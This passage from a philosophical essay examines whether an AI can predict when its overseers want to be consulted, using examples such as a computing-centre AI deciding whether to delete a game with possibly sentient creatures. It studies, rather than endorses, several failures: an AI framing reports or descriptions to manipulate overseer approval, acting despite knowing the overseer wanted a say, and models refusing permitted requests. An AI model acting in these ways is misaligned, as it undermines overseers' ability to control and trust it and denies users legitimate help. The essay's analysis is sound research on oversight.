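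McDowell doubted that an outsider could predict how a community would use a word without even trying to make sense of its admiration for the things it praised. He accepted that the outsider could predict the word's use without sharing that admiration.

"The kind of thing she wants to be asked about" could easily be shapeless too. Suppose the overseer of a computing centre wants to be asked before the AI dismisses the night cleaner, takes a retired engineer's photograph down from the lobby wall or answers an insulting letter. She does not want to be asked before it spends two million on a new cooling plant. Neither cost nor reversibility explains the difference. Now suppose the AI is about to replace the recorded voice on the company's phone menu with a clearer one. The old voice belonged to a receptionist who died in the spring. The change is free and instantly reversible, and no customer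 will complain. A colleague who has noticed that the overseer hates to see people treated as though they didn't count would know to ask her.

However, Väyrynen points out that McDowell was removing a prejudice against the idea that value words are shapeless, not proving that they are. Väyrynen found no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature, and the strongest claim he saw anyone defend was that value words are shapeless for all we know. A critic of flagging who relies on McDowell alone has therefore shown only that premise 3 could be true.

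Väyrynen also argues that shapelessness has nothing special to do with value. People can't say what all painful experiences have in common without using the idea of pain. Biologists classify parts of the body by categories that stay the same when the underlying genes change. Philosophers have failed to define "horse" and "red" in other terms. This makes it easier to believe that consultation wishes are shapeless, because they no longer have to resemble moral judgements. But it also weakens what the critic can conclude, because a category can resist definition in other terms and still be learnable from examples. Software recognises horses in photographs very reliably, and nobody had to define a horse first.

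### Whatever people can learn

In "Ethical Particularism and Patterns" (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith base their reply to views like McDowell's on learnability. People learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases and largely agree with one another. If the examples had nothing in common except the word, they would give no information about the next case, and the agreement would be inexplicable. They conclude that there must be a pattern in the features of the cases themselves. It may be a pattern that nobody can state, just as most people can recognise an ungrammatical sentence without being able to state the rule it breaks.

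Suppose the log records twenty yes-or-no features of each decision, such as whether anyone owns the file. That allows 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible descriptions. If the log covers 500 of them, 1,048,076 remain open, and 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁰⁷⁶ different rules fit the log. Nearly all of these rules take about as long to state as a list of every verdict. If the overseer's wishes followed a rule like that, her deputy could never have learned to predict them, yet deputies do learn to predict what their overseers want, often within months. Her wishes must therefore follow one of the comparatively few rules that have some structure.

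That seems right to me as far as it goes, but it shows that a pattern exists for a learner like the deputy.

The deputy grew up with roughly the same reactions as the overseer, so she didn't need to learn from a case that people mind being forgotten. A few months of examples were enough for her because she had so little left to learn. Her success is therefore weak evidence of how many examples a machine would need.

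Simon Blackburn's reply to McDowell, in the same volume, locates the pattern in people's reactions. Blackburn is a non-cognitivist, but he accepts that the things people value may have no neutral feature in common. The things people find funny don't have one either, and people's laughter unites them. On this view, someone who wants to predict which jokes will work should study the audience. Väyrynen also quotes Blackburn's later remark that bad people "moralize badly, but need not be confused". Two overseers can likewise understand the word "harm" equally well and still disagree about what counts as harm, so an AI can't settle what one of them wants by clarifying what her words mean.

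None of these philosophers was writing about machines, but their views lead to different predictions about a flagging system. If McDowell is right, a system that learns only from neutrally described cases will keep making mistakes on novel decisions however long the log grows, and people who know the overseer will find the mistakes baffling. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, the mistakes should become rarer as the cases become more varied, even if nobody explains why she cared. If Blackburn is right, the system should improve as it gets better at modelling her reactions, and more detail about files and contracts should help much less.

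The CoinRun experiments give Jackson, Pettit and Smith some support, since agents learned to pursue the coin without being given any explanation when it was moved in a small share of levels. But the coin looks the same in every level, while treating someone as though they didn't count can take forms as different as a dismissal and a phone menu.

### The atheist in the bishop's office

Bernard Williams took a position between these in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). He thought an observer could learn to anticipate how a community uses a value word without sharing the community's values, but only by grasping imaginatively what the word is for. An observer who treated the word as just an odd way of sorting neutral facts couldn't do it.

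An atheist who runs a bishop's office can know that the bishop will want to see a request to bury a dog in the churchyard, even if no one has ever made such a request. He thinks the sacraments do nothing, but he understands what consecrated ground means to the bishop. A clerk who had only memorized which letters went to the bishop last year might treat the request as routine grounds maintenance and not show it to him.

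Williams's position fits the flagging proposal fairly well. It implies that an AI needs a good model of what matters to its overseer but doesn't have to care about those things itself. (Premise 4 concerns whether having such a model already amounts to doing philosophy.) It also suggests testing whether the AI has grasped the point of her wishes by having it predict which changes to a case would alter them. For example, the AI should expect the overseer to lose interest in the phone menu if the receptionist had left for a better job and asked the company to remove her voice.

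The model has to include her reasons for wanting to be *asked*, which can differ from her reasons for the decision itself. She may want to be asked about the cleaner's dismissal because she doesn't trust the AI to be fair, in which case her wish should fade as the AI proves itself. Or she may think that a person should have to answer for taking away someone's job, and then her wish will remain even if the AI always decides as she would. The record looks the same in both cases until she starts to trust the AI.

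### No vehicles in the park

Lawyers have long had to apply old words to cases nobody foresaw. In a 1958 exchange in the *Harvard Law Review*, the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. Hart thought such a rule has a core of plain cases, such as an ordinary car, which people can settle from the meaning of "vehicle". In doubtful cases outside the core, such as bicycles and roller skates, somebody has to consider what the rule ought to achieve.

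Fuller replied that people rely on a rule's purpose even in plain cases. He imagined local patriots who want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is plainly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule forbids it. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man nods off upright at three in the morning while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the first man has slept in the station, but it would be strange to fine him and let the other go.

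If Fuller is right, an AI can misread even an instruction that plainly covers the case. The overseer's order to close unused programs covers the game as clearly as the park rule covers the truck. Someone would doubt whether to close the game only if they had an idea of the order's purpose, which was presumably to stop wasting machines on things nobody would miss.

Hart's later book *The Concept of Law* (1961) raises a harder problem for the critic, using the example of a child's electric toy car. The people who made the rule wanted peace and quiet in the park, and they were thinking of cars and buses. They never considered whether they would give up a little of that quiet so that children could play, so their aim is unsettled on this point until the toy car turns up. When they then choose, they are making their aim more definite rather than discovering what they had wanted all along.

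The overseer may be in the same position. In every case she has dealt with, the loss of something irreplaceable came together with harm to a person, so she may never have needed to ask herself which of the two bothered her. Even if an AI knew her reasons up to this afternoon perfectly, they might not settle whether she wants to hear about the creatures. She would still give some reply on the told-now reading, but to predict it the AI would have to work out how she would extend her reasons, which could depend on her temperament or even on a documentary about octopuses she saw last week.

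### What an agent has to pass on

American agency law comes closest to a legal duty to flag. In law, an agent acts on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of the rules courts apply to these relationships. Section 8.11, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes in shortened form, requires an agent to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts when the agent knows that the principal "would wish to have the facts", or when they are material to the agent's duties. The full section also covers wishes that the agent has reason to know about. The principal can narrow the duty by saying what she wants, and it does not apply when the agent has a superior duty to someone else not to disclose the facts.

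Section 8.11 doesn't list the facts that an agent must report, and no list would be enough. Suppose an agent is buying a warehouse and learns that the city plans to build a railway next to it. A principal who means to store antique clocks there will want to know about the vibration. One who means to resell the building will want to know how the railway will affect its price. One who wants only the stone, and will remove it before work on the railway starts, may not care at all. The agent has to know what the building is for to work out which facts each principal would want.

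Other parts of the *Restatement* rely on purpose explicitly. Section 2.02 (reproduced in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*) limits an agent's authority partly by the principal's objectives as the agent reasonably understands them. Under an official comment (quoted by the online course provider Sophia), agents are to interpret their instructions so as to further purposes they know or should know. In *Defining agency and its scope*, DeMott (2015), who was the Reporter for the *Restatement*, explains that an agent has to go by what the principal would wish at the time the agent decides how to act. DeMott describes an agent as an extension of the principal, unlike some fiduciaries, who act as substitutes charged with someone's best interests. This standard is close to the told-now reading of the overseer's wishes, and far from one based on what she might conclude after months of reflection.

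The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) include two further rules that would matter in the computing centre. Under section 3.09, an agent's authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. A human manager who found the creatures could not rely solely on the order to free up capacity. Under section 8.06, an agent who seeks a principal's consent to something otherwise disloyal must first disclose the material facts that would reasonably affect her judgment, unless she has shown that she already knows them or doesn't want to know them. This standard would also help an AI describe the game fairly to the overseer, but only if the AI knew what affects her judgment.

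Agency law supports a weaker claim than premise 3, though. Under section 2.02, an agent should use the principal's own meaning where the agent knows it, and otherwise read her words as a reasonable person in the agent's position would. An agent who has never learned this principal's reasons can therefore fall back on a general sense of what people want. An agent who interprets ambiguous instructions reasonably isn't liable even if the principal later objects, as Sophia's course explains. That rule makes sense for a mistake about a warehouse, but it does little to help when an agent fails to flag a decision that nobody can reverse. The law also assumes that agents are people. *Governing AI Agents* notes that the *Restatement* does not count computer programs as agents, and that it is unclear how anyone would determine what an AI system "knows" or "should know".

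### Minds she has never heard of

Some novel decisions involve a concept the overseer never had, so it can't have been part of her past reasons. In an online discussion about whether AI could learn human values, one participant imagined a stranger who knocks on the door, explains that he can make emulated minds, which run as software, and asks for permission. The person at the door has never heard of such minds and doesn't yet have a view on whether she cares about their welfare. She has to form one, perhaps by comparing them with things she already knows about, reading some philosophy and noticing which thoughts make her feel concern.

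This is a serious problem for an AI that has to predict her *answer*, but a smaller one for an AI that only has to decide whether to flag a decision to her. If the AI tells her it is about to switch off a working copy of a dead customer's mind, she will probably know within seconds that she wants a say, although she may need months to decide what to do. She has never thought about emulated minds, but she understands customers, copies and death, and the AI can describe the decision in those terms.

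Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, considers what happens when no such description is possible. He expects an AI far more intelligent than people to have options that human concepts hardly fit. No human can give a direct example of an option that humans couldn't imagine, so he writes invented memoirs by people whose purpose is to serve ants. In one, the humans can tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infectious disease, and a fungus kills the colonies. In another, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has given up on asking the ants what they want. It decides that they would probably like to travel close to the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop at accelerated speed.

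Conitzer doubts there is any fact about what the ants would want here, because ants that understood the question would have to be different creatures. If the Council chose to maximize the ants' pleasure and minimize their pain, it would be acting mainly on its own idea of what is good for them. The told-now reading fails in the same way, because some decisions may have no fair description that the overseer could follow.

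Unlike ants, people can want to be asked about things they don't understand. An overseer could tell the AI to consult her before doing anything it can't explain to her. But if the AI were as far beyond her as Conitzer supposes, this rule might cover most of its work, including a lot of harmless engineering. She would want to be consulted only about the inexplicable things that matter, so the AI would again need to know what matters to her. The game is different, because she can understand that something in it may be suffering.

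### A weaker premise 3

Taken literally, premise 3 is too strong, because an AI can make the right choice about a novel decision without knowing the overseer's reasons. The game uses two fifths of the centre's machines, nobody has seen anything like it, and deleting it is permanent. An AI that asks before any large, strange and irreversible action will ask before deleting the game, even if it never considers the creatures. This is Christiano's argument from irreversibility and the use of resources, and it probably covers many of the cases people worry about.

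The pattern covers fewer novel decisions when the danger looks like routine. Suppose the AI backs up the game every night, runs the copy on a spare machine for an hour to check that it works, and then erases it. The original is untouched, the test uses almost no resources, and in every similar case on record the overseer didn't want to be asked. But each night a population of the game's creatures may live for an hour and then vanish. An AI would have a reason to ask only if it knew, or had learned to act as if it knew, that the overseer worries about whoever might get hurt.

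In situations like this, evidence about her reasons helps far more than additional cases do. In the earlier worked example, the AI gave the harm rule a probability of 8%, and 50,000 more familiar cases didn't change it. Suppose she says she wanted to hear about a deleted file because somebody would have been badly hurt. Suppose also, again with invented numbers, that she would say this 60% of the time if she followed the harm rule and 10% of the time if she followed either of the other rules. Her remark raises the probability of the harm rule to about 34%, and a second, independent remark like it raises the probability to about 76%.

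But people can be wrong about their own reasons. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977 that shoppers who compared four identical pairs of stockings strongly preferred the pair on the far right. When the researchers asked why, none of the shoppers mentioned its position. An overseer might similarly say she was worried about a customer when she was mostly worried about her boss. Her words also need interpreting, as Kripke's sceptic would point out, because "somebody" may or may not include a creature in a game. The AI therefore has to treat her stated reasons as further evidence, to weigh against her behaviour and what it knows about people in general.

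A defensible version of premise 3 would say that when a novel decision looks routine, knowing why the overseers cared is usually the best evidence of whether they want to be asked, and that a realistic consultation record seldom makes up for not knowing. Even knowing all their reasons may not be enough if they have never decided how far those reasons extend, or can't understand the decision at all. This version claims that extending the pattern without knowing the reasons is difficult and takes more work, whereas the original premise claimed it was impossible. A developer could also meet the objection by finding good evidence of people's reasons outside the consultation record.

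## Whether predicting the overseers' reasons amounts to doing philosophy

Suppose the overseer has told the AI in the computing centre more than once that she cares about being asked because she worries about whoever might get hurt. The AI has excellent evidence of her reason, but it still has to work out whether her worry extends to creatures in a game, and premise 4 counts that as philosophical work. If the premise is false, the AI is only predicting a person, and the critic's conclusion doesn't follow even if the other three premises are true.

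### Extending a concept to an unfamiliar case

The case for premise 4 depends on a view of what philosophy is for. Dai's *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) begins with the idea that philosophy is what people do when a question confuses them and they have no established way to answer it. Machine-learning systems often go wrong on inputs unlike their training data. Humans sometimes notice that a case lies outside their experience, and feel confused instead of confidently applying what they know. Dai's examples include whether to give moral weight to insects. He thought philosophical reasoning might let people extend what they know to such cases in a principled way, while machine-learning algorithms extrapolated more or less at random.

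Carlsmith compares people's intuitions about familiar cases to training data. A philosopher proposes an analysis of a concept, tests it on odd cases, and revises the analysis or the intuitions until they fit together. For example, someone might analyse knowledge as justified true belief. But a man who happens to read the right time off a stopped clock has a justified true belief about the time, and most people would deny that he knows it.

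Carlsmith adds that there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept, such as when deciding whether "morally acceptable" applies to using pigs in medical experiments. People may still care a great deal about extending their concepts in their own way, even if they can't say what that way is. He therefore wants AIs to do "human-like" philosophy, the kind humans would endorse on reflection. Teaching it may be more like bringing someone up in a culture than teaching mathematics.

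On this view premise 4 looks true almost by definition, since "whoever might get hurt" is a concept and the game is an unfamiliar case. But the view makes philosophy very broad. Carlsmith's examples of philosophical questions include whether a hot dog is a sandwich. By that standard, a receptionist does philosophy when she decides that electric scooters belong in the bicycle shed, and her colleagues can usually predict her decision. Supporters of flagging wanted to avoid harder, contested questions on which nobody can mark an AI right or wrong. The critic has to show that predicting whether humans want to be consulted sometimes requires answering those harder questions.

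A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* suggested that even the feeling of confusion might have a simple statistical basis. If a coin lands heads 1,000 times and then tails, a learner that began by treating every bias as equally likely becomes less sure of the coin's bias, and the standard deviation of its estimate rises from about 0.0010 to 0.0014. An AI could treat such a rise as a signal to stop and ask.

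This would help when events contradict what the AI expects. But the game may not contradict its expectations, since no customer uses it and closing it would free exactly the capacity the AI predicted. The confusion Dai describes comes from not knowing whether a concept applies, so an AI that never considered the concept of harm might not be confused.

### Two honest descriptions, two answers

Manipulation is Carlsmith's main example of philosophy that AIs can't hand back to people. He expects very capable AIs to be much better at predicting and controlling human responses than parents are with their children or advertisers with their customers. Everyone can see that brainwashing is manipulative, but people have no well-developed view about subtler kinds of influence, such as emotional rhetoric.

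An AI that wanted to avoid manipulating people might not be able to ask them what counts as manipulation. They might not understand the case, or there might not be time. Explaining the case could also raise the question of whether the AI was manipulating them, because it might know that one wording would lead them to answer A and another to answer B.

Suppose the AI writes the overseer's weekly report, and has noticed that she approves more of its plans when the good news comes first. It considers whether she would want a say in the order. She would say there was no need to ask if the AI told her it was going to put the main results at the top, but she would insist on being asked if it told her it was going to arrange the report so that she was more likely to agree with its plans. Both descriptions are true. To know which reply to go by, the AI has to decide which description is fair, and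 that is much of what it was already unsure about.

The same thing can happen with the game. Computing centres often move a running program by copying its memory to a second machine, starting the copy and deleting the original. If the AI says it is about to move the game to another machine, the overseer will tell it to go ahead. If it says it is about to copy the creatures and destroy the originals, she will want to be asked. Both descriptions are accurate, so the AI can't use accuracy to choose between them. Derek Parfit imagined a similar case, in which a device scans a traveller's body, destroys it and builds an exact replica on Mars, and philosophers still disagree about whether the traveller survives.

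Suppose an overseer hears a description of a decision and replies "ask me" or "don't ask me". If she would give the same reply to every fair description, the told-now reading has one answer and the AI only has to predict it. If her reply would depend on the description, there is no single answer until someone chooses which description she hears.

If the AI flagged a decision whenever *some* true description of it would make an overseer want to be asked, it would ask about almost everything, because a true description can make almost anything sound momentous. For example, "I am about to destroy a record that nobody will ever be able to reconstruct" is true of deleting many temporary files. The AI's designers could limit it to fair descriptions, but they would then need an account of what makes a description fair.

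A better remedy is to predict what she would say after reading both descriptions. This makes fairness partly an empirical question, because she can say whether the second description told her something important that the first left out. She might laugh and say that moving the game is fine, or be disturbed, but either way she would give one reply.

This seems adequate for an AI that predicts her about as well as a colleague could. A far better predictor might foresee that she will say "ask me" if she reads the alarming description last and "don't ask me" if she reads it first. It would then have to decide which order was fair. The problem therefore gets worse as the AI gets better at predicting her, which is a difficulty for a proposal that relies on prediction.

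### Weak and strong competence

The best reply to the critic is that flagging takes some philosophy, but not the troublesome kind. It comes from an online discussion about the safety of advanced AI, in which one participant distinguished two kinds of competence. *Strong philosophical competence* is the ability to reason well about all philosophical questions, including questions in metaethics, such as whether moral judgements can be true, which seem to have no empirical answer. *Weak philosophical competence* is the ability to reason well about complex questions that ultimately have empirical answers, even though nobody can test those answers yet.

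The participant's example of such a question was whether an AI would do something that the people concerned would ultimately regard as terrible if they were informed. Answering it may take a lot of careful thought about concepts, but it is a question about what certain people would think.

We can expect AIs to acquire weak competence because it is useful for many tasks, so developers will want it, and because developers can select for it. They can do this by giving AIs problems that require this sort of reasoning and whose answers are already known. However, the participant expected weak competence only by the time AIs approach strong superintelligence, and worried that strong competence might not follow. Flagging requires weak competence much sooner, because people already give AIs long stretches of unsupervised work.

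To test flagging directly, developers could ask overseers which of several hundred unusual decisions they would want a say in. They could then train the AI on every case except those of one kind, such as decisions involving animals, and see how well it predicts the overseers' answers on the cases held back. Holding back a random tenth of the cases would test much less, because the AI would have trained on similar ones. If the AI kept predicting well when other kinds were held back, that would be some evidence that it could handle kinds nobody had listed.

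Another participant in the discussion said that particle physics and the science of consciousness also fit the definition of weak competence, and that an AI could be superhuman at both and still misjudge what people would find terrible. The first participant answered that an AI that was good at several such fields without being trained in any of them would probably have the general skill. That may be right, but many people who excel at physics don't notice when they have offended a colleague. Developers would do better to test whether AIs can predict when people want to be consulted than to infer this skill from success in other subjects.

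### Which of her wishes are empirical facts

The reply works best on the told-now reading, where a tester can describe the game to the overseer and get her answer within a minute. She may use the word "hurt" in a way that no philosopher would defend, or be swayed by a documentary about octopuses, but the AI only has to predict how these facts about her affect her answer. Weak competence is enough here, except where different fair descriptions would get different answers from her or where she couldn't understand any description.

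The stated reading is also empirical. The AI can look up what she said, and where her words are unclear, there is often a fact about what she meant. But as the example of Fuller's truck showed, interpreting an order sensibly can require some idea of its purpose.

If wanting to be consulted is judged afterwards, the overseer can report that evening whether she is glad the AI asked. She can't observe how she would have felt if it hadn't, so comparing the two involves guesswork. Forecasting how events will affect her judgment is difficult but not especially philosophical. The greater danger is that developers who reward an AI for her satisfaction afterwards give it an incentive to control how she learns what happened, which raises the question of manipulation again.

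The reply is weakest on the reflective reading. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that if the truth in some area depends on people's attitudes, AIs should find it easier to discover, because what people would care about in hypothetical circumstances is verifiable. On that view, what the overseer would want after months of reflection is as much an empirical question as what she wants now.

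But someone would first have to say which circumstances. She might reach one conclusion after six months of reading about animal suffering, and another after six months of arguing with engineers who think it is confused to talk about software suffering. An experimenter could in principle find out what she would conclude under either programme, but couldn't determine by experiment which programme counts as *her* reflection. Choosing one means taking a view about what makes reflection go well, and people disagree about that for philosophical reasons.

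It is also unclear when the reflection would end. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* compares philosophy to an imaginary computer that can revise its output at any time. If the computer ever reaches the right answer, it stops making changes, but nobody watching can tell whether it has finished. Similarly, the overseer might decide after six months that the AI should have asked her, and after nine months that it didn't need to, without knowing which conclusion would last.

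The same essay divides philosophical reasoning into three parts. People propose new ideas and arguments, they evaluate existing ones, and their experiences cause inner changes that affect how they later do both. Dai thought machine learning might approximate the evaluation, but that there was too little data to learn how people propose ideas and no way to observe the inner changes. On the told-now reading, the overseer mostly evaluates a single description, so the AI can avoid most of what Dai thought was hard to learn. But months of reflection involve all three parts many times, and a small error at the start could lead to a very different conclusion.

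Carl Shulman has proposed a way around this, according to Bentham's Bulldog. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to reason in different ways, see which did best on questions that people can check, and trust that AI's answers to the rest. For flagging, they could select the AI that best predicted people's immediate replies and then trust its predictions about what people would want on reflection. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that the best way of reasoning might be different for questions people can't check. That seems quite likely here, since people reflect partly to correct their first reactions.

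### Predicting a doubt without resolving it

Flagging a question might require the AI to predict that people would find it philosophical, to reason about it as they would, or to reach the right answer. These three abilities are easy to confuse because philosophers use all of them.

Christiano's distinction between noticing a question and answering it implies that an AI can flag a question without having the right answer. The overseer would want to be asked about the game because she would *doubt* whether the creatures can be hurt. The AI only has to predict this doubt, which it can do without taking a position on what being hurt is or who counts as someone. This is a serious problem for premise 4 as it stands, because the critic's argument depends on the AI having to take such a position.

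The AI does have to know which doubts the overseer would take seriously. Someone could wonder whether a spreadsheet suffers when it recalculates, but she wouldn't want a message about it. The difference between the spreadsheet and the creatures might be hard to defend philosophically, but predicting her attitude to each takes ordinary knowledge of people. Her attitudes will also change as opinions about artificial minds change.

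The AI has to predict what would matter to an overseer, whether or not she would call it philosophical. She might agree that it is a deep question whether a deleted file still exists in some sense, and still not want to be consulted about it. Or, as with the condolence letter, she might want a say without finding anything philosophical in the question.

Sometimes the AI does have to reason as she would. Suppose it plans to pause the game for a week and keep a stored copy. If told, she might compare the pause to putting a patient under anaesthetic and want a say, or she might compare it to closing a laptop and not mind. To predict which comparison she will make, the AI has to follow her thinking for a step or two, much as Williams's observer follows a community's values without sharing them. The AI can still check its prediction against her reply.

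Some recent experiments tested whether language models can notice what matters. Lazar reports in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that his group asked models to pick out the morally relevant features of 1,000 short written cases, chosen from more than 4,000 it had generated. The models picked out much the same features after the researchers added irrelevant details or a surrounding chat transcript. The group judges moral reasoning by whether it is sensible and well argued, since people in a democracy reasonably disagree about deep moral questions. That standard also suits flagging, because a model can flag a decision without knowing the right answer.

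Lazar also notes that anyone who has summarised a real situation in fewer than 500 words has already noticed most of what is relevant in it. The AI in the computing centre starts with a list of running programs and the resources they use. A model that would immediately notice the creatures in a written case might never look inside the game to find them.

### How much a mistake would matter

Carlsmith gives some reasons to worry less. He thinks an AI doesn't need sophisticated philosophy to recognise that people don't want it to do the most dangerous things it could do, such as killing everyone, escaping onto other computers or lying about its motives. People also often get philosophical questions wrong, and most of these mistakes do lasting harm only if they set civilization on a permanently worse path. An AI that means well and is unsure can often ask.

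He adds that questions often matter less as cases become stranger. Someone who values life may be unsure whether a self-copying pattern in a computer program is alive, but whatever makes the case unclear may also make the pattern less valuable. This point doesn't clearly apply to the game. Its creatures are unusual because they run on a computer, which doesn't obviously make suffering milder.

Lazar disputes that avoiding extinction takes little moral skill. An AI may have to choose among actions that each carry some small risk of catastrophe, or weigh a tiny chance of enormous harm against a likely everyday benefit, even if it never faces an explicit option to kill all humans. Philosophers find such choices very hard. That difficulty matters less for flagging, because an overseer would presumably want to hear about any decision with a known risk of catastrophe, and the AI can leave the weighing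 to her.

In January 2026, Dai replied that Carlsmith's essay understated the difficulties. Human feedback on philosophy is slow and expensive, and there is no trustworthy standard to check it against. Human evaluations also don't seem safe when a superhuman AI is optimizing for a good score. AIs might look philosophically competent while lacking important parts of human philosophy, and people might discover this too late to stop. Because philosophers disagree so much, a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. Developers would therefore have to impose their own tradition on everyone or have AIs somehow reproduce the whole range of traditions, and Dai found neither acceptable.

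On the told-now reading, flagging avoids much of this because the overseer's own reply is the standard. Disagreements among philosophers don't affect that standard, although disagreements within a group of overseers do. Two of Dai's points still apply. An AI that learns from the overseer's approval may learn to describe its decisions so that she doesn't mind being left out, and its competence could have gaps that no test reveals. In a comment on his 2019 essay, Dai had already warned that AIs might fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody yet knew existed.

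### Knowing the wish and ignoring it

Carlsmith separates the *capability* to do human-like philosophy from the *disposition* to do it. He expects sufficiently advanced AIs to acquire the capability by default. A superintelligence would be able to predict how humans would extend their ethics to a new case, but it might not be disposed to act on that prediction. If he is right, premise 4 could be true and flagging could still work for the most advanced AIs, because they would already have the skill the critic describes, provided they were also disposed to cooperate. The objection would then apply mainly to earlier systems, which people may rely on before AIs have the capability.

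The objection concerns an AI that doesn't know its overseer wants to be asked. An AI that correctly predicts this but goes ahead without asking has a fault of disposition, though the two cases can look the same from outside. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes new kinds of failure in a model built for long-running tasks. Anyone investigating an unwanted action by such a model has to ask whether it misjudged people's wishes or disregarded them.

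Investigators could describe the decision to the same model in a separate session and ask whether the overseer would have wanted a say. If the model answers no, it probably lacks the ability to predict her wishes. If it answers yes, that doesn't prove it ignored her wishes the first time, because the investigators' description pointed out what the model would have had to notice on its own. The model may have the information that people care about creatures that seem to feel things, but not have used it while deleting old programs.

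A disposition to ask may also be least reliable in novel decisions. Lazar and his colleagues wrote 100 sets of seven statements, ranked each set from least to most worth choosing, and had models choose between these and other statements. A coherent model should choose a statement more often the higher it ranks in its set. One model without the later training that gives a chatbot its character scored 10% on their measure of coherence, and the best models scored 70% to 80%. Models were more coherent on statements similar to their alignment training. Lazar suspects that a model's trained character weakens on unfamiliar subjects, but his group had not yet tested this.

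Training can also affect capability and disposition together. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* argues that training an AI to be more aligned with people can suppress or distort its philosophical reasoning, because such reasoning might lead it away from human values. Lazar and his colleagues tested whether models would help users get around unjust, illegitimate or absurd rules when helping would harm nobody. OpenAI's GPT models refused nearly as often in these cases as in control cases where refusing was justified, while Claude and Gemini were better at telling the two apart. Lazar attributes the unjustified refusals to the models' training rather than a lack of ability. A model with the same habit might find the creatures, understand that they could matter, and close the game anyway because its orders were to close unused programs.

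## Whether broad human data supply what the records lack

In the worked example, the AI in the computing centre knew little about people beyond what 500 logged cases showed. Developers now start from a language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of human writing. In novels, court judgments, advice columns and family quarrels on internet forums, people often explain why somebody should have asked them first. The best reply to the objection relies on this *broad human data*, meaning the text and behaviour from which a model learns about people in general. These data cover far more than any consultation record.

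On this reply, premise 2 is true but not a serious problem. Countless rules fit the log, but a model that has learned from human writing will treat most of them as very unlikely. Premise 3 also looks like less of a problem, because people often write down their reasons, so the model doesn't have to infer from a list of deleted files why anyone minds losing things. The overseer's deputy learned to predict her within months because the two women already shared most of their reactions. A language model has read about those reactions, which may help it nearly as much as sharing them would. People also often write about how ideas like "harm" extend to unusual cases, so a model might learn to extend them too, without any philosophical reasoning that its developers would have to check.

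### Predictions that should be easy

Christiano made an early version of this argument in *Corrigibility*, where he claimed that even a crude model of a person can predict that she doesn't want an AI to lie to her. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who is much more pessimistic about alignment, had suggested that such predictions seem easy only to humans. Christiano disagreed because he thought that judging whether a described plan misleads someone is a fairly easy prediction problem compared with inventing the deception. An AI that can devise a plan to deceive her should therefore be able to predict that she would object.

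This is a good argument about lying, because a deceptive plan works only if somebody ends up with a false belief. An AI that chose the plan for that reason has already represented the deception, which is what its overseer would object to. But closing the game frees two fifths of the machines whether or not anything lives in it, so the AI can make that plan and carry it out perfectly without ever representing the creatures. Christiano's comparison therefore gives much less assurance about accidental harm, which is the kind that flagging has to catch.

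Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, defends a more forgiving standard. He thinks it plausible that AIs built with current methods will have strange motives, made of whatever drives and habits did well in training. Image classifiers are strange too. Someone can alter a photograph of a cat so that a classifier gets it wrong when no human would, but classifiers are still reliable enough to be useful on most new photographs. He also imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty in every training case but differs from it in some others. Two honest people would also disagree about some far-fetched cases, and we might still trust both in an unusual situation.

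Carlsmith criticizes some pessimists for relying on the point that too many functions fit any limited set of data. If this were enough to make a system fail outside its training, he says, machine learning wouldn't generalize as well as it does. That is a fair criticism of anyone who stops at premise 2.

But he wants AIs to follow instructions without resisting shutdown or seizing power, which is different from flagging well. An AI that closes the game as ordered meets his requirement. His comparison with cats also concerns whether an AI will *choose* the options that fit its instructions, and he explicitly sets aside whether it will be hard to build AIs that *know* which options those are. The part of his case that bears on flagging is his view that early training on human text gives models human-like concepts such as honesty.

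### The three rules again

In the worked example, the ownership rule started with a probability of 0.90, the harm rule with 0.08 and the criticism rule with 0.02. Suppose training on human writing changes these to 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05, because the writing includes so many accounts of people who wanted a say before somebody got hurt. Both sets of numbers are invented. The 500 logged cases still fit all three rules equally well, so they don't change the new probabilities. But the AI now asks the overseer about the game, because it puts the chance that the overseer wants to be asked at 70% instead of 8%.

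The better starting probabilities also keep the AI from learning something false. With the old ones, it closed the game without asking, took her silence for consent and became more confident that it had been right. Now it asks her, and if she says she did want to be asked, the probability it gives the harm rule rises to about 98%, even with the 5% error rate.

However, the 70% assumes that she would count the creatures among the beings that can be harmed, or at least take the possibility seriously. The harm rule can fit everything people have written about hurting customers, children and dogs without settling whether it covers the creatures. If the model assigns a 40% chance to her taking the possibility seriously, the probability that she wants to be asked falls to 0.70 × 0.40, or 28%, and the AI closes the game without asking. It would ask only if the chance of her taking it seriously were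 above about 71%. Human data have made the right rule more probable, but the AI's decision now depends on the probability it assigns to her applying that rule to the creatures.

Whether real models extend such words to new cases as people do is an empirical question. The relevant experiments mostly measure how well models predict what people choose or what they think is wrong, which is a different task from predicting what they want to be asked about.

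### Ten million choices

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a model meant to predict human behavior in general. Centaur is Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B, trained further on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices.

The team first tested Centaur on people whose data it had not been trained on, a tenth of the participants in each experiment. They measured its average negative log-likelihood. A score of *x* means that the model gave people's actual choices a typical probability (geometric mean) of e⁻ˣ. Centaur's score of 0.44 corresponds to 64%, compared with 57% for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments and 56% for the original Llama.

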